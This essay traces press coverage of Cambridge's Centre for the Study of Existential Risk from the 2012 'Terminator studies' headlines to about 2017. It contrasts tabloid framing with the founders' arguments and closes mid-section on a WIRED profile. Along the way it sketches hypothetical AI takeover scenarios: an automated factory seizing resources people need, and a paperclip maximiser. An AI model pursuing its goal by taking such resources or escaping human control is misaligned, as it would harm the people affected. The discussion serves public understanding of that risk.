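# Press coverage of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, from the "Terminator studies" headlines of 2012 to 2026

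## What CSER is and how it announced itself in 2012

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) is an institute at the University of Cambridge. Its staff study threats to human survival, especially those from human technology, and look for ways to reduce them. Its founders were Huw Price, then the university's Bertrand Russell Professor of Philosophy; Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal and a former president of the Royal Society; and Jaan Tallinn, a software engineer who had helped create Skype. The university's press office announced their plan for CSER on 25 November 2012, and much of the press introduced it as a centre for "Terminator studies".

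An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of permanent and drastic damage to humanity's prospects. In an interview for Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Managing Extreme Technological Risk*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, later CSER's executive director, gave the examples of an asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs and a nuclear war whose survivors could not rebuild civilisation. The founders used the term more narrowly at first. In *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*, an essay for the New York Times, Price (2013) limited it roughly to catastrophic risks that are "our fault", reasoning that asteroids and volcanoes were better studied and arguably less of a threat. As a result, CSER emphasised new technology in all its public communication.

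Reporters seized on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine with the full range of human intellectual abilities, and possibly more. Nobody had built one in 2012. Ó hÉigeartaigh contrasted AGI with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion but could not have played checkers.

In the Terminator films, which began in 1984, a military computer network called Skynet becomes conscious, turns on its makers and starts a nuclear war. It then builds humanoid robots to kill the survivors, and sends some of the robots back in time to kill the future leader of the human resistance, or his mother before he is born.

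The founders differed over which risk worried them most, and a story about CSER could as fairly have opened with a laboratory virus as with a robot. Tallinn focused on AI. Price became interested in it through Tallinn but was somewhat less pessimistic. He wrote in his essay that he had not seen a strong case for Tallinn's gloomier estimates, though he also saw no compelling reason to expect that humans would come through the arrival of smarter machines in good shape. Some years later, when the Templeton interviewer asked which risk kept him up at night, Price picked AI, because he expected it to turn out either very well or very badly, with little in between. Rees put biology first. He told the same interviewer that making a nuclear weapon takes large, special-purpose facilities that inspectors can find, whereas the equipment for altering a virus is small, has legitimate uses and is found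 in many university laboratories. He thought a computer takeover was possible but rather remote.

### Before the press release

Price and Tallinn met in the summer of 2011, when they shared a taxi in Copenhagen and Price asked Tallinn what he was working on. Price was about to move to Cambridge, where he already knew Rees, and he thought he could help connect Tallinn and Rees and their circles.

On 1 February 2012 Tallinn gave a public lecture in Cambridge, which Loveless (2012) summarised in *The Intelligence Stairway* for the university's Centre for Science and Policy. Tallinn described a staircase of agents that had controlled the Earth's future, each of which lost control to something it had produced. Self-replicating genes came first, and evolution acting on them eventually produced humans. Human technology was now taking over from evolution, and AGI might come next. He thought AGI would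 most likely arise by accident, from a bug in a program, and said only that the probability was above zero. Much of this reappeared in the November press release. Loveless already drew the comparison with fiction, opening the summary with clever computers and robots bringing human existence to an end and then assuring readers that this is "not the plot of a science fiction film".

The first notice of the centre seems to have reached almost nobody. It was a two-sentence post titled *New x-risk organization at Cambridge University*, published in April on LessWrong, a forum whose members discuss AI and reasoning. The replies were mostly about Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who was one of the advisers, and whether his involvement was a good sign. At the end of June, the Kurzweil Library published a statement from the founders under the project's name at the time, *The Cambridge Project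 for Existential Risk* (2012). It listed dangers from AI, biotechnology and artificial life, nanotechnology, and extreme climate change, giving each equal space. The founders said that the seriousness of these risks was hard to assess, and that this was itself a cause for concern. They also named eight advisers and invited offers of support.

In late November another LessWrong member wrote *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge makes headlines* (2012), and said they had first heard of CSER an hour earlier. If a regular on that forum hadn't heard of it, most of the public probably hadn't either.

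CSER and the University of Cambridge give different dates for the centre's founding. CSER celebrated its tenth anniversary in December 2021, counting from the taxi ride (CSER, 2021), while *Existential Risk*, the university's case study for the national assessment of research, dates the founding to November 2012. CSER was not yet a working institute on either date. When the press release went out, it had no employees and its founders were still looking for seed money. New Scientist's story on the launch, *Mega-risks that could drive us to extinction*, accurately described an initiative that "wants to create a centre".

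### What the press release argued

The University of Cambridge titled its release "Humanity's last invention and our uncertain future" and opened it with a 1965 argument by Irving John "Jack" Good, a mathematician who had broken codes with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park. Good argued that a machine that far surpassed any human at every intellectual activity could design a better machine, since designing machines is an intellectual activity. The better machine could then design one better still. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind, and people would never need to invent anything else.

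The press office made a small mistake here and a more interesting cut. It placed the paper in New Scientist. In fact Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) came out in the series Advances in Computers, and Toon (2016), in *Can machines become more intelligent than man?*, gives the title of Good's New Scientist article of that year as "Logic of Man and Machine". The cut concerns the phrase "last invention". Good attached a condition to it: the machine had to be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Writers almost always drop that clause, as Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, complains, and the press office dropped it too. It was the part that bore most directly on CSER's purpose. A reader who had met it in the opening lines would have known that the worry was about control. Without it, "last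 invention" sounds like a prophecy of doom, which is close to the reverse of what Good meant, since he thought human survival depended on building the machine soon. (The release does report that hope, and then asks whether technology might end humanity instead.)

The second paragraph also mentions, correctly, that Good advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001: A Space Odyssey*. As a result, the film best known for HAL, a ship's computer that kills its crew, appeared in the story three paragraphs before CSER did.

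When the release does mention CSER, it lists the centre's subjects as biotechnology, nanotechnology, extreme climate change "and even artificial intelligence". The "even" is misleading, because more than half of the release's twenty paragraphs are about AI and AGI. The release doesn't describe an engineered plague or explain how climate change might threaten humanity. Nearly all the quotations are from Price. Rees, who would have talked about biology, is not quoted and gets one sentence, about his career and books.

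Price also passed on a remark that proved easy to repeat. Tallinn had told him that in his pessimistic moments he felt more likely to die from an AI accident than from cancer or heart disease. Price offered this to show that Tallinn, a practical man in the software business, took the danger seriously. It is weak evidence about AI, since it is a secondhand report of how one person felt when he was pessimistic.

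Price and Tallinn's more substantial argument for taking AGI seriously comes later. They reasoned that matter can think, because brains do, and that computers, unlike brains, don't have to fit inside a skull. The power of chips was also doubling about every two years. They therefore thought it irresponsible to assume that machines would never match human intelligence. They suggested that the critical moment might come when computers could write programs and develop technology as well as people can.

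One can object that people could have faster chips without knowing what program to run on them. Price dealt with this better in his New York Times essay two months later. He asked doubters to say how intelligent a machine could get, whether as intelligent as a fish or an early mammal, and then to name the next thing biology did that no machine could do. He had no idea what the answer might be. His challenge shifts the burden of proof more than it settles the matter, and he conceded that, for the foreseeable future, human researchers might not be able to work out how the brain produces intelligence.

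The passage that matters most for the later coverage is Price's comparison with gorillas. He asked readers to imagine competing for resources with the dominant species. Gorillas are going extinct, he said, because humans arrange the environment to suit themselves in ways that harm gorillas, not because humans are actively hostile to them. By the same reasoning, an AGI could cause a catastrophe for humans without being hostile, conscious or humanoid. In his essay, Price also gave a more everyday example, which he credited to others worried about AI, of an automated furniture factory with the simple goal of making more furniture. The factory works out that it could do this by taking over resources that people need to stay alive.

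This differs from the Terminator films, in which Skynet deliberately makes war on humanity. Someone who fears a hostile machine will look for signs of malice or propose keeping AI away from weapons, while someone who understands the gorilla comparison will worry about a machine that efficiently does what its owners asked for, when they asked for slightly the wrong thing. The comparison is limited because humans never designed themselves to look after gorillas, whereas engineers can at least try to build machines that look after people. It still explains the concern in four lines, without mathematics, but the press office put it in the fourteenth paragraph.

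Near the end, Price addressed the problem of ridicule. He granted that some of these ideas seem far-fetched, the stuff of science fiction, but insisted that this was part of the point. He argued that if the risks are significant, it is "an additional danger" that they should stay outside "serious" investigation for sociological reasons. If researchers avoid a real risk because the subject is embarrassing and could hurt their careers, everyone is less safe, because nobody will find out how large the risk is or how to reduce it.

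Price's argument is conditional, and he was careful to say that the risks were poorly understood. It shows that laughter is not evidence for or against an idea, but it does not show that AGI is dangerous. Taken alone, it would justify a research centre for any alarming idea that people laugh at, so the earlier arguments are still needed to explain why AGI risk deserves one. It also gave CSER an unusual stake in its own press coverage, because by Price's reasoning a silly headline about the centre slightly increased the danger that it existed to reduce.

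### The "media splash" and what it was for

In a comment under the LessWrong post, Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that CSER had run "a deliberate and well-orchestrated 'media splash' campaign" over the past week. He was then project manager at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), an Oxford centre working on similar questions. He had no official role at CSER yet, but he was in touch with its founders. He meant this approvingly. FHI planned to support the new centre, and he thought that even getting the term "existential risk" into circulation was a gain.

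The founders had good reasons to want attention. In 2021, Tallinn recalled that the field had faced three problems ten years earlier: funding, talent and reputation. These problems reinforced each other, because academics will not stake their careers on a subject without money or standing, and donors hesitate to fund a subject that no respected academic will work on. Cambridge's name could help with all three. Price told the press office that he wanted to give these questions "the prominence and academic respectability that they deserve". A press campaign can bring prominence within a week, but respectability takes longer, and the wrong kind of prominence can set it back.

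It is hard to say how much CSER gained from the publicity around its launch. The best evidence is *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study*, which CSER's new acting manager posted in August 2013, nine months after the launch. By then an existing Cambridge humanities research centre had agreed to host CSER, and the founders and FHI had submitted a promising joint application for a large European grant, which was still under review. The money in hand was a donation from Tallinn. Of the four prominent academics the update names as having joined the advisory board, only Stephen Hawking was not already on the June 2012 list. The press may have had little to do with Hawking's joining, the hosting agreement or the grant application.

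The word "Terminator" appears nowhere in the release. Reporters added the films themselves, but the press office had given them similar material. It had mentioned Kubrick, a "Pandora's box", risks at "extinction level" and a man who half expected an AI to kill him, and had included Price's own admission that it could all sound like science fiction. The founders' professions also invited light coverage. *Ensuring the human race has a long-term future*, a University of Cambridge page for donors, says that a philosopher, a scientist and a software engineer could be the first line of a joke. CSER had not yet published any research, so reporters had no finding to lead with. It also had no laboratory to photograph, and picture editors could easily get stills of Arnold Schwarzenegger instead.

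## The "Terminator studies" stories of November 2012

The Associated Press, whose stories newspapers around the world reprint, covered CSER on the day of the press release without mentioning the Terminator. Hui (2012), in *Cambridge to study technology's risk to humans*, asked whether computers could become cleverer than people and take over, and the only film Hui mentioned was *2001*. Hui also included new quotations from Price, who admitted that people tended to regard AI as "a flakey concern", but said that since nobody knew how serious the risks were, or how soon they might come, "dismissing the concerns is dangerous". He worried about "machines that are not malicious, but machines whose interests don't include us".

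Other reporters reused those remarks. *Will machines kill mankind?* (Legge, 2012) repeated them in The Independent the next morning, along with a mention of the Will Smith film *I, Robot* and a photograph of a Toyota robot playing the violin. Both stories are calm and mostly accurate, but they cover only AI, so a reader of either would not have learned that CSER also meant to study biotechnology and climate change. Much of the launch coverage (the stories that followed the press release) had the same fault, even when it didn't mention the Terminator.

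### Who called it "Terminator studies"

The Daily Mail is the most likely source of the label. Its headline referred to a "Terminator centre", and *Cambridge University set to open centre for 'terminator studies'* (2012), an agency story in Millennium Post, credited the Mail. Early on 26 November, *Cambridge University To Open "Terminator Center" To Study Threat From AI*, a post on the technology news forum Slashdot, had already quoted almost the same sentences from an unnamed article. Dice's *Cambridge University vs. Skynet* also credited the Mail's website with drawing attention to the launch.

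The Sun is the other paper that may have been first, since its hour of publication is unknown. Fox News carried The Sun's version in the United States, with "Terminator studies" in the first sentence, and illustrated it with two stills from the studio that released the first film. The Sun and the Mail shared so much wording that one paper probably rewrote the other, or both rewrote the same copy.

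Neither paper seems to have got the phrase from CSER. The press office had not used it, and none of these writers attributed it to a founder. But both papers put it in quotation marks, so it looked like a nickname someone had given the centre. The Mancunion's *Cambridge to begin 'Terminator Studies'*, by a student journalist in Manchester, then reported it as a nickname, saying that unnamed people were "dubbing" the centre a Terminator Studies department.

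The tabloids also said CSER would study the "four greatest threats" to the human species: AI, climate change, nuclear war and rogue biotechnology. That list isn't in the press release, which mentions nanotechnology but not nuclear war and doesn't rank the threats.

Rees may be the source of the four items, if not of their ranking. Andy Coghlan's New Scientist story, the opening of which CSER reposted on its website, lists the same four dangers without the word "greatest" and quotes Rees directly after them. When Rees listed the risks himself in a radio interview for WNYC Studios, he began with nuclear war. He could have given reporters the examples, and somebody at a tabloid could have presented them as the top four, but this is a guess. Satherley (2012), in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to humanity?*, a New Zealand story dated 25 November, instead credits the list to the Huffington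 Post. *Robogeddon*, the story that ran in the site's British edition, HuffPost UK, doesn't contain the list. Either the Huffington Post ran another story or Satherley got the credit wrong.

Wherever the list began, news outlets soon presented it as CSER's own programme. StrategicRISK, a trade magazine for risk managers, gave it in *Cambridge University to open new centre to study threat* as what the centre proposed to study, without mentioning that a newspaper had supplied it. The financial newswire RTTNews also repeated the list, in *Cambridge Univ To Open Center For "terminator-like Studies"*, and misnamed the institution the Centre for the study of "External Risk".

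### The BBC story beside the press release

The BBC's story is the most useful one to compare with the press release because the BBC was not a tabloid and other writers trusted it. It ran under the headline *Risk of robot uprising wiping out human race to be studied*, with a picture of the Terminator. Two sentences in, the writer lists biotechnology, artificial life, nanotechnology and climate change as the subjects CSER will study, but not AI or robots.

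The omission looks like a copying error. CSER's website, which HuffPost UK quoted at length, listed dangers from AI first, and then from biotechnology and artificial life, nanotechnology and climate change. The BBC's story, though about a robot uprising, gave the same list in the same order without AI. Perhaps the writer thought the headline had covered it.

In the University of Cambridge's release, Price had called it a danger to leave any significant risks unstudied, and he had told the Associated Press that dismissing the concerns was dangerous. The BBC reported that "the scientists" thought it dangerous to dismiss concerns of "a potential robot uprising". It quoted only the word "dangerous", which came from one philosopher, Price.

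Price argued that somebody should find out how large the risk is because nobody knows, but a reader of the BBC's version would more likely conclude that scientists at Cambridge expected a revolt. The word "uprising" also implies a grievance against whoever is in charge, and the point of Price's gorilla comparison was that a machine would not need one. The BBC story left out the comparison and instead explained how Skynet became self-aware and "fought back".

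Near the end, the BBC story quotes Price's line about machines that are not malicious. The line contradicts the headline, and the writer doesn't reconcile them. The BBC credits Price's words to the news agency AFP, though they match what he told the Associated Press. He may have said the same thing to both. The story ends with a joke that the centre will open next year if the human race survives.

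Very little in the story is false, but it misleads through what it puts first and what it compares its subject to. A patient reader could have worked out Price's view from the final paragraphs, but someone who saw only the headline and picture would have come away with something close to the opposite.

Many people read the BBC's version second-hand. The Next Web's *Cambridge University announces research centre to study the risk of robots* (2012) relayed it with the words "believe it or not" and "Terminator style", but added that the risks need not be as theatrical as Skynet. SiliconANGLE's *Center For Study Of Existential Risk To Assess "Terminator" Threat* (2012) took the BBC's list, which left out AI, and introduced it with the tabloids' phrase "four greatest threats". The result, available by 27 November, was a story about the Terminator threat that did not list AI among the great threats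 to humanity.

### The Register, Time and New Scientist

The Register, a British technology site, worked mainly from the press release. Its writer mentioned the Terminator and HAL in the first sentence and added nuclear war to the list of subjects. The body of the story fairly reported Tallinn's remark that he sometimes felt more likely to die from an AI accident than from cancer. But the line under the headline, "You're more likely to die from robots than cancer", presented that occasional feeling as a fact about the reader.

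TIME's *Rise of the Machines* has more film references than most of the stories, but it is also one of the better ones. It mentions the Terminator repeatedly, and its picture shows robots from Fritz Lang's *Metropolis*. But TIME also interviewed Price, who said he enjoyed such films but thought their success had helped make the issues "seem not entirely serious". He insisted that CSER would look beyond AI. On biotechnology, he said the number of people it would take "to wipe us all out is declining quite steeply". The story also gives a real example of automation moving too fast for its supervisors, the "flash crash" of May 2010, when automated trading sent the Dow Jones index down almost 1,000 points within minutes before it recovered. The Associated Press story has fewer film references, but TIME's told readers more about what CSER was for.

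Coghlan's story in New Scientist began with a play on "the end is nigh" and put robots that escape human control first among the dangers. It named no films, which made it stand out in the only count anyone seems to have made at the time.

### The count of sixteen stories

*Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge makes headlines*, a LessWrong post from the week of the launch, linked to 16 stories. In the replies, a reader called Manfred reported that 8 of them had a picture from the Terminator films and 11 referred to the films in the text. Mentions of HAL were less common. Only New Scientist's story had neither a Terminator picture nor any mention of HAL or Schwarzenegger.

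This is good evidence that Terminator framing (presenting AI risk through the films' killer robots) was common in the launch coverage, but poor evidence of how common it was. One person counted, and nobody checked the count. The post had described its links as "a small selection", and Google News was listing 119 sources at that point. The 16 were also not all independent, since the Hindustan Times and the Economic Times seem to have run the same story under the same headline. Judging by its address, one link led to an article about a Disney robot that could catch grenades. The sample left out Legge's story, which mentions HAL but not the Terminator, and a plain retelling of the press release that CSER kept on its website.

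A simple tally also doesn't show who was responsible for the Terminator references. Rees, a founder of CSER, wrote one of the 16 articles himself, for the Guardian. It ran under a heading about Terminator studies, but another reader pointed out that the Terminator appeared only there, and that the text below was a short, clear account of existential risk, with no science fiction and more about other dangers than about AI. Rees wrote that new hazards could be so catastrophic that "even a tiny probability is disquieting".

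### Why robots, and why it mattered

Within the week, the technology columnist Wendy Grossman wrote in net.wars' *Robot wars* (2012) that CSER had listed many threats but everyone had fixed on "KILLER ROBOTS". She had just taken part in a radio discussion that also focused on robots, although she thought synthetic biology was a much more immediate danger. She argued that people instinctively credit anything that moves by itself with intelligence, so they think a robot vacuum cleaner is smarter than a modern dishwasher, though she thought the reverse was true.

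She may be right about the instinct, but there are more ordinary explanations. The press release had itself emphasised AI, and killer robots were already in the news. The week before, the campaign group Human Rights Watch had called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, and on 21 November the Pentagon had signed a policy on them. TIME opened its story with the Pentagon, and HuffPost UK closed its story with Human Rights Watch. Both stories conflated Human Rights Watch's fear of weapons too crude to tell a soldier from a civilian with Price's fear of machines that were far too capable.

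Anders Sandberg, a researcher at FHI, gave the fullest analysis of the coverage in *Terminator studies and the silliness heuristic*, published by the Oxford Uehiro Centre. Sandberg argues that editors want contrast, which staid old Cambridge contemplating a wild future provides, and don't mind if readers find a story silly as long as they don't find it dull. Editors illustrate the story with images everyone already knows, which for automation gone wrong means the Terminator, even when the researchers have explained that the real threat is quite different. Other outlets then copy the story or comment on it, distorting it a little more each time. The public, including journalists, form their impression of the subject from this coverage, and that impression shapes the next story.

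The November stories fit the first three steps closely, and SiliconANGLE's hybrid list is a clear example of the third. Sandberg gave no data for the last step, which is a claim about what readers come to believe. Researchers tested that kind of claim only later.

Sandberg worried about a habit he named the silliness heuristic, in which people dismiss a claim because it looks silly, without examining it. A claim can look silly because it offends common sense, seems to make no practical difference, would embarrass the listener in company if taken seriously, or is politically unacceptable. A serious argument also seems sillier by association when it appears next to a picture of a red-eyed metal skull.

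Sandberg conceded that the habit of ignoring strange ideas is useful. Nobody should fund research into the risk of summoning demons, and plenty of people would put machine intelligence in the same category. But he answered that this instinct comes from past experience and is unreliable about things that have never happened. If experts disagreed about whether an asteroid would hit the Earth, most people would happily pay astronomers to find out, and experts did disagree about AI. This is a fair reply to someone who won't consider the question, but it doesn't settle how strange an idea must be before ignoring it is reasonable. In the comments, Sandberg admitted that drawing this line was the interesting problem.

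Sandberg didn't think researchers had an easy solution. They could be so boring that no popular paper would cover them, and talk about "reducing the risk of intelligence excursions", but then the public and the people who award grants wouldn't care either. They could speak only to important people, who are just as prone to the heuristic and often more afraid of looking foolish. They could play down everything radical in their work, but then they would be avoiding the ideas that made it worth doing and constantly trying to hush up colleagues who mentioned them. Sandberg preferred to build a case slowly, leading people from one sensible proposition to the next until they reached a conclusion they would once have laughed at. He admitted that this can't be done in a sound bite and might take a lifetime. CSER had just done nearly the opposite, getting a week of publicity before it had any research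 to show.

### Mockery, and the case for publicity

Some of the coverage was mildly mocking. In *Waiting for the end of the world*, published in the New Statesman, Brooks (2012) joked that it was late to open such a project, given that the Mayans had predicted the world would end that December, and called Rees a "noted doom-monger". *Existential risks*, a column in Hürriyet Daily News, remarked that there was a foundation for almost everything, and now there was one to worry about clever machines.

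The Hooded Utilitarian's *The Terminator Time Travels to Cambridge University to Study Nietzsche* was a longer piece of mockery that included a serious objection. In this letter, an English professor who studies superheroes congratulated CSER on being willing to look even sillier, then asked why it talked about technology as if technology were a species. Phrases about "our descendants or our conquerors", and about humans merging with machines, reminded the professor of eugenics and Victorian fears about racial mixing. The professor did not deny that the technologies might be dangerous. Some of the language does invite the comparison, but the letter treats all of it as CSER's own, when much of it came from articles and lectures that CSER had linked to as reading. The objection also doesn't refute the gorilla argument, which doesn't require the machine to resemble a race or a species.

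Coverage that took the Cambridge group seriously could also contain errors. Bryan Appleyard of the Sunday Times thought the group understood the issues better than Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California. According to Appleyard, Yudkowsky had implied that a rule against killing babies would be easy to program into a machine. MIRI's *Once again, a reporter thinks our positions are the opposite* (2012) replied that its researchers had been arguing for a decade that this was extremely difficult. Appleyard also admired Price's remark that human minds occupy a tiny corner of the space of possible minds, a point Yudkowsky had been making for years. MIRI told Appleyard about the mistake, but he denied making one.

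Not everyone in the field minded the publicity. On LessWrong, Ó hÉigeartaigh welcomed the spread of the term "existential risk", and the original poster agreed, guessing that the number of people who had heard it must have doubled a few times that day. The poster still wished that journalists who had to use Hollywood would at least pick the right part of the film. A humanoid robot hunting people with a gun was "worse than useless", whereas a computer network that launched nuclear missiles was not completely far-fetched. Another member found the Terminator a workable place to start, because in their experience conversations moved on from there through drones and Skynet to general AI, with people stopping wherever they felt comfortable. This is a reasonable defence of using the Terminator in conversation, where someone is present to supply the next step, but most of the newspaper stories stopped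 at the first or second step.

Rees seemed more amused than annoyed. Brooke Gladstone, who interviewed him for WNYC Studios after playing a clip from *The Terminator*, admitted that journalists love stories about imminent destruction. Rees agreed that the film robots had given the story about the centre "all the ingredients of a good story", and said he had been amazed by how positive the response was. Gladstone added that the amount of coverage depends on the potential mayhem and has very little to do with its likelihood. Rees agreed and saw this as a reason to have the centre, because somebody had to work out which risks deserved attention when the ones that made the best copy might be the least probable.

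## 2013 to 2019: Hawking, Rees and CSER's attempts to change the story

Ten months after the "Terminator studies" headlines, Rees gave the closing speech at the British Science Festival in Newcastle. He complained that people in rich countries worry about air crashes and carcinogens in food, while politicians ignore disasters that haven't happened yet and could arrive as unexpectedly as the 2008 financial crisis. The Independent's report of the speech, *Stephen Hawking's on the team*, had Hawking in the headline instead of Rees. It paired Hawking, the Cambridge cosmologist and probably the best-known scientist then alive, with a joke about the absence of Bruce Willis, who saves the Earth from an asteroid in *Armageddon*. Hawking had recently become an adviser to CSER, but the story doesn't quote him.

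The body of the story covered much more of CSER's subject than most of the launch coverage had. It closed with six scenarios: cyber attacks, bioterrorism, food shortages, pandemics, runaway climate change and "malign computers". Only the last concerned AI, and it was the weakest entry because it described computers that turn "hostile" and stop performing as designed, whereas Price's imagined furniture factory causes a catastrophe while performing exactly as designed. The paper's paraphrase of the speech also mentions computers that turn hostile, so Rees himself may have supplied the word. Even readers who had never seen the 2012 headlines could have come away expecting a malicious machine.

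Reporters also used famous names as evidence. Whitehead's *Cambridge University study centre focuses on risks that could annihilate mankind* appeared in the South China Morning Post a month after CSER's first public lecture, which the university had advertised for 26 February 2014. She began with supercomputers and a man-made virus, admitted that both sounded like Hollywood plots, and then offered the "calibre of advisers" as proof of how seriously people took the issue. The four advisers she named were a cosmologist, an economist, a zoologist and a geneticist, so on AI, at least, their support showed little more than that the question was respectable.

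### Hawking's warnings and CSER's

In 2014 Hawking began to warn about AI himself. In May he published an article on the subject with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, and in December he told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". This was his own opinion, as CSER had no agreed view of how likely that was and its founders openly disagreed.

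Reporters often put Hawking's warning and CSER side by side. In December 2015 Cambridge announced a second institute, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, with Price as its head. Business Insider's *Cambridge University is opening a £10 million centre* quoted Hawking's sentence from the BBC interview and discussed CSER in the next paragraph, without mentioning that he was one of its advisers. The Center for Genetics and Society, an American group, reposted a commentary that set his warning next to the founding of CSER. Neither writer claimed that Hawking spoke for CSER, but a reader could easily have taken his sentence as its official opinion.

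CSER also used Hawking's name. CSER's *Hawking on existential risk, inequality, and humility* (2016) promoted a Guardian article by "CSER adviser Stephen Hawking". The passage CSER chose lists climate change, food production, overpopulation, epidemic disease and ocean acidification, but not AI. CSER therefore linked Hawking to a wider set of dangers than reporters usually did, while strengthening its own association with him.

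Rees had a milder version of the same problem. Scientific American's 2015 interview with him, *Meet the Co-Founder of an Apocalypse Think Tank*, opens with an introduction that gives a robot takeover as its example of CSER's work and lists Hawking first among the contributors. Rees then talked mostly about biology. He ranked "bioerror and bioterror" highest for the next 10 to 20 years, and expected rules on dangerous experiments to be as hard to enforce as the drug laws. He said some AI experts expected human-level machines with their own goals before the middle of the century, while others thought this remote and worried more about "dumb" robots such as military drones.

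### The Guardian profile of August 2014

The Guardian's long profile of CSER, published on 30 August 2014, is the best documented case of the centre's dealings with a newspaper. The headline described a "scientific A-Team" (after the television series about soldiers of fortune) saving the world from killer viruses, rogue AI and a "paperclip apocalypse". The reporter interviewed Rees, Price, Tallinn and the Cambridge economist Partha Dasgupta. Ó hÉigeartaigh had suggested concentrating on the high-profile names, so journalists' habit of approaching CSER through its famous members was partly CSER's own choice.

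Shortly afterwards, Ó hÉigeartaigh described on an online forum how the piece had come about. He had no complaint about the diligence of the reporter, who had asked for background reading beforehand, and he thought Price's and Tallinn's explanations came across very well. But he had found it harder than expected to explain the ideas to someone new to them. He also suspected a mismatch between the reporter, who disliked technology because of what social media was doing to society, and the people he met, who feared that technology might kill everyone.

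He complained mainly about a set of catastrophic scenarios that the newspaper had asked him to supply. The text he sent was more cautious than the one it published. On geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate to counter global warming), he had written that the scientific consensus was against using it without thorough study and wider public involvement, though pressure to use it might grow as the climate worsened. His example of a modified virus had also been less extreme. The editors kept the basic dangers and cut most of the qualifications. He observed that editors tend to see qualifiers as padding, but that removing them can make a reasonable claim unreasonable.

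One of the qualifications was a comparison with flying. He had asked the reporter to make clear that these were worst cases worth studying, and that each might have, say, a 1% chance of happening. He argued that society shouldn't accept a 1% chance of catastrophe any more than an airline passenger should accept a 1% chance of a crash. He saw CSER's job as working out which risks were plausible and reducing that 1% to 0.00001%, or one in ten million. He thought the article only "sort of" got this across.

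The comparison is weak because airline safety analysts can count flights and crashes, but nobody has a record of past human extinctions. The 1% was only an illustration. But it explains why someone might work on a disaster they don't expect to happen, and without it the scenarios read as predictions.

The paperclips came from a conversation in which Ó hÉigeartaigh and the reporter had been struggling with the question of why people couldn't outsmart a machine that was smarter than they were. Ó hÉigeartaigh briefly mentioned the "paperclip maximiser", a toy example from research papers in which a very capable AI with the trivial goal of making paperclips causes a catastrophe by pursuing it too well. He hadn't included it in his written text. The newspaper printed it as though the Cambridge group literally feared paperclips, and he thought it looked very silly there, "possibly deliberately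 so".

He and his colleagues considered limiting themselves to pieces they wrote, or insisting on seeing and editing the final copy, which many newspapers refuse to allow. MIRI, the Californian research group, had cut back sharply on interviews, which he thought sensible on the whole. FHI still gave many and had spent a couple of years building a list of "safe hands" journalists, which he said had made its coverage better and less variable. He leaned towards letting the Guardian article fade without drawing attention to it, but he asked the forum whether it had done more harm than good.

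Most of those who answered thought it had done good. One called it by far the least sensational coverage they had seen from an outsider to the field, and estimated that the previous two articles they had read were about 30% Terminator references. Another thought the reporter's confusion helped, because he served as the newcomer to whom others explain everything. A reader who worked in public relations advised CSER to answer such articles with its own posts and videos. One sceptic questioned Ó hÉigeartaigh's standard of comparison, arguing that simplifying is an editor's job and that a simplified article may still leave people better informed than before. Ó hÉigeartaigh agreed, but worried about cases where "scientists think we need to learn more" turns into "scientists say don't".

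These people already followed the subject and were grateful for any attention that wasn't mockery, so their approval is weak evidence about Guardian readers in general. Ó hÉigeartaigh had also asked friends who knew nothing about the field. Their impression was better than he had expected, but he had asked only a couple of them.

A month later another journalist used the same paperclip example much more effectively. In *Apocalypse soon*, a New Statesman profile of FHI and CSER, McBain (2014) credited it to Bostrom and followed it with an explanation from Daniel Dewey, a researcher who had left Google for FHI. Dewey said that telling a machine to achieve a simple goal, and do nothing else with a dramatic effect on the world, turns out to be very difficult. His explanation makes the example look like a research problem. McBain also passed on Bostrom's version of the gorilla argument, and never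 mentioned the Terminator. She listed Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk among CSER's advisers, but most of her quotations came from people who worked on the subject.

### CSER's people in their own words

Price had already tried writing for a newspaper himself, in a New York Times essay in January 2013. The essay began with the taxi ride and Tallinn's fear of dying in an AI accident, but it also included the view of a Cambridge zoologist who found AI risk far-fetched and was more worried about designer bacteria.

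Price also avoided the argument about whether machines can really think. He thought the important question was whether a machine could control its surroundings better than people do, which it might manage even if it could never write philosophy or appreciate the sublime. This distances the risk from Skynet more thoroughly than complaining about film stills would, because Skynet's story starts when it becomes conscious.

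At the end of the essay, Price borrowed Tallinn's comparison with seat belts. Wearing one makes sense even if an accident is unlikely, he wrote, yet many people don't bother in taxis because they are optimists, think caution isn't cool or, if they are English, don't want to hurt the driver's feelings. He suspected that worrying about catastrophe had "similar image problems". The essay seems to have persuaded few of its commenters. A forum post, *NYT Article about Existential Risk from AI*, complained that the commenters didn't seem stupid but either missed the point or repeated stock objections. This is only one reader's impression, but it suggests that misleading headlines were only part of CSER's difficulty.

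In interviews, CSER's people controlled very little beyond their own answers. When Price explained AI for a science radio programme, Jackson (2016) promoted the episode in *Will an artificially intelligent robot steal your job?* with a question about robots taking over the world "terminator-style" and a mention of Skynet.

The University of Cambridge had full control of its own film, *AI: Humanity's Last Invention?*, which probably dates from 2018 or early 2019. In it, the university's researchers talked about better medical diagnosis and safer driving, Rees asked who would share in the wealth that AI creates, and Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted leading scientists to work with people who study the technology's ethical effects. The film was much broader and calmer than the 2012 press release, but the university still took the title from Good's most ominous phrase, again leaving out his condition about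 keeping the machine under control.

### From robots to superheroes

WIRED's British edition put CSER on its front page in early 2017, and CSER listed this among its achievements in its *Quarterly Report April 2017*. The profile, *Meet Earth's Guardians* (Benson, 2017), called the researchers "real-world X-men and women". It opened with 50 scholars discussing threats to civilisation at a candlelit dinner in a fourteenth-century Cambridge library.

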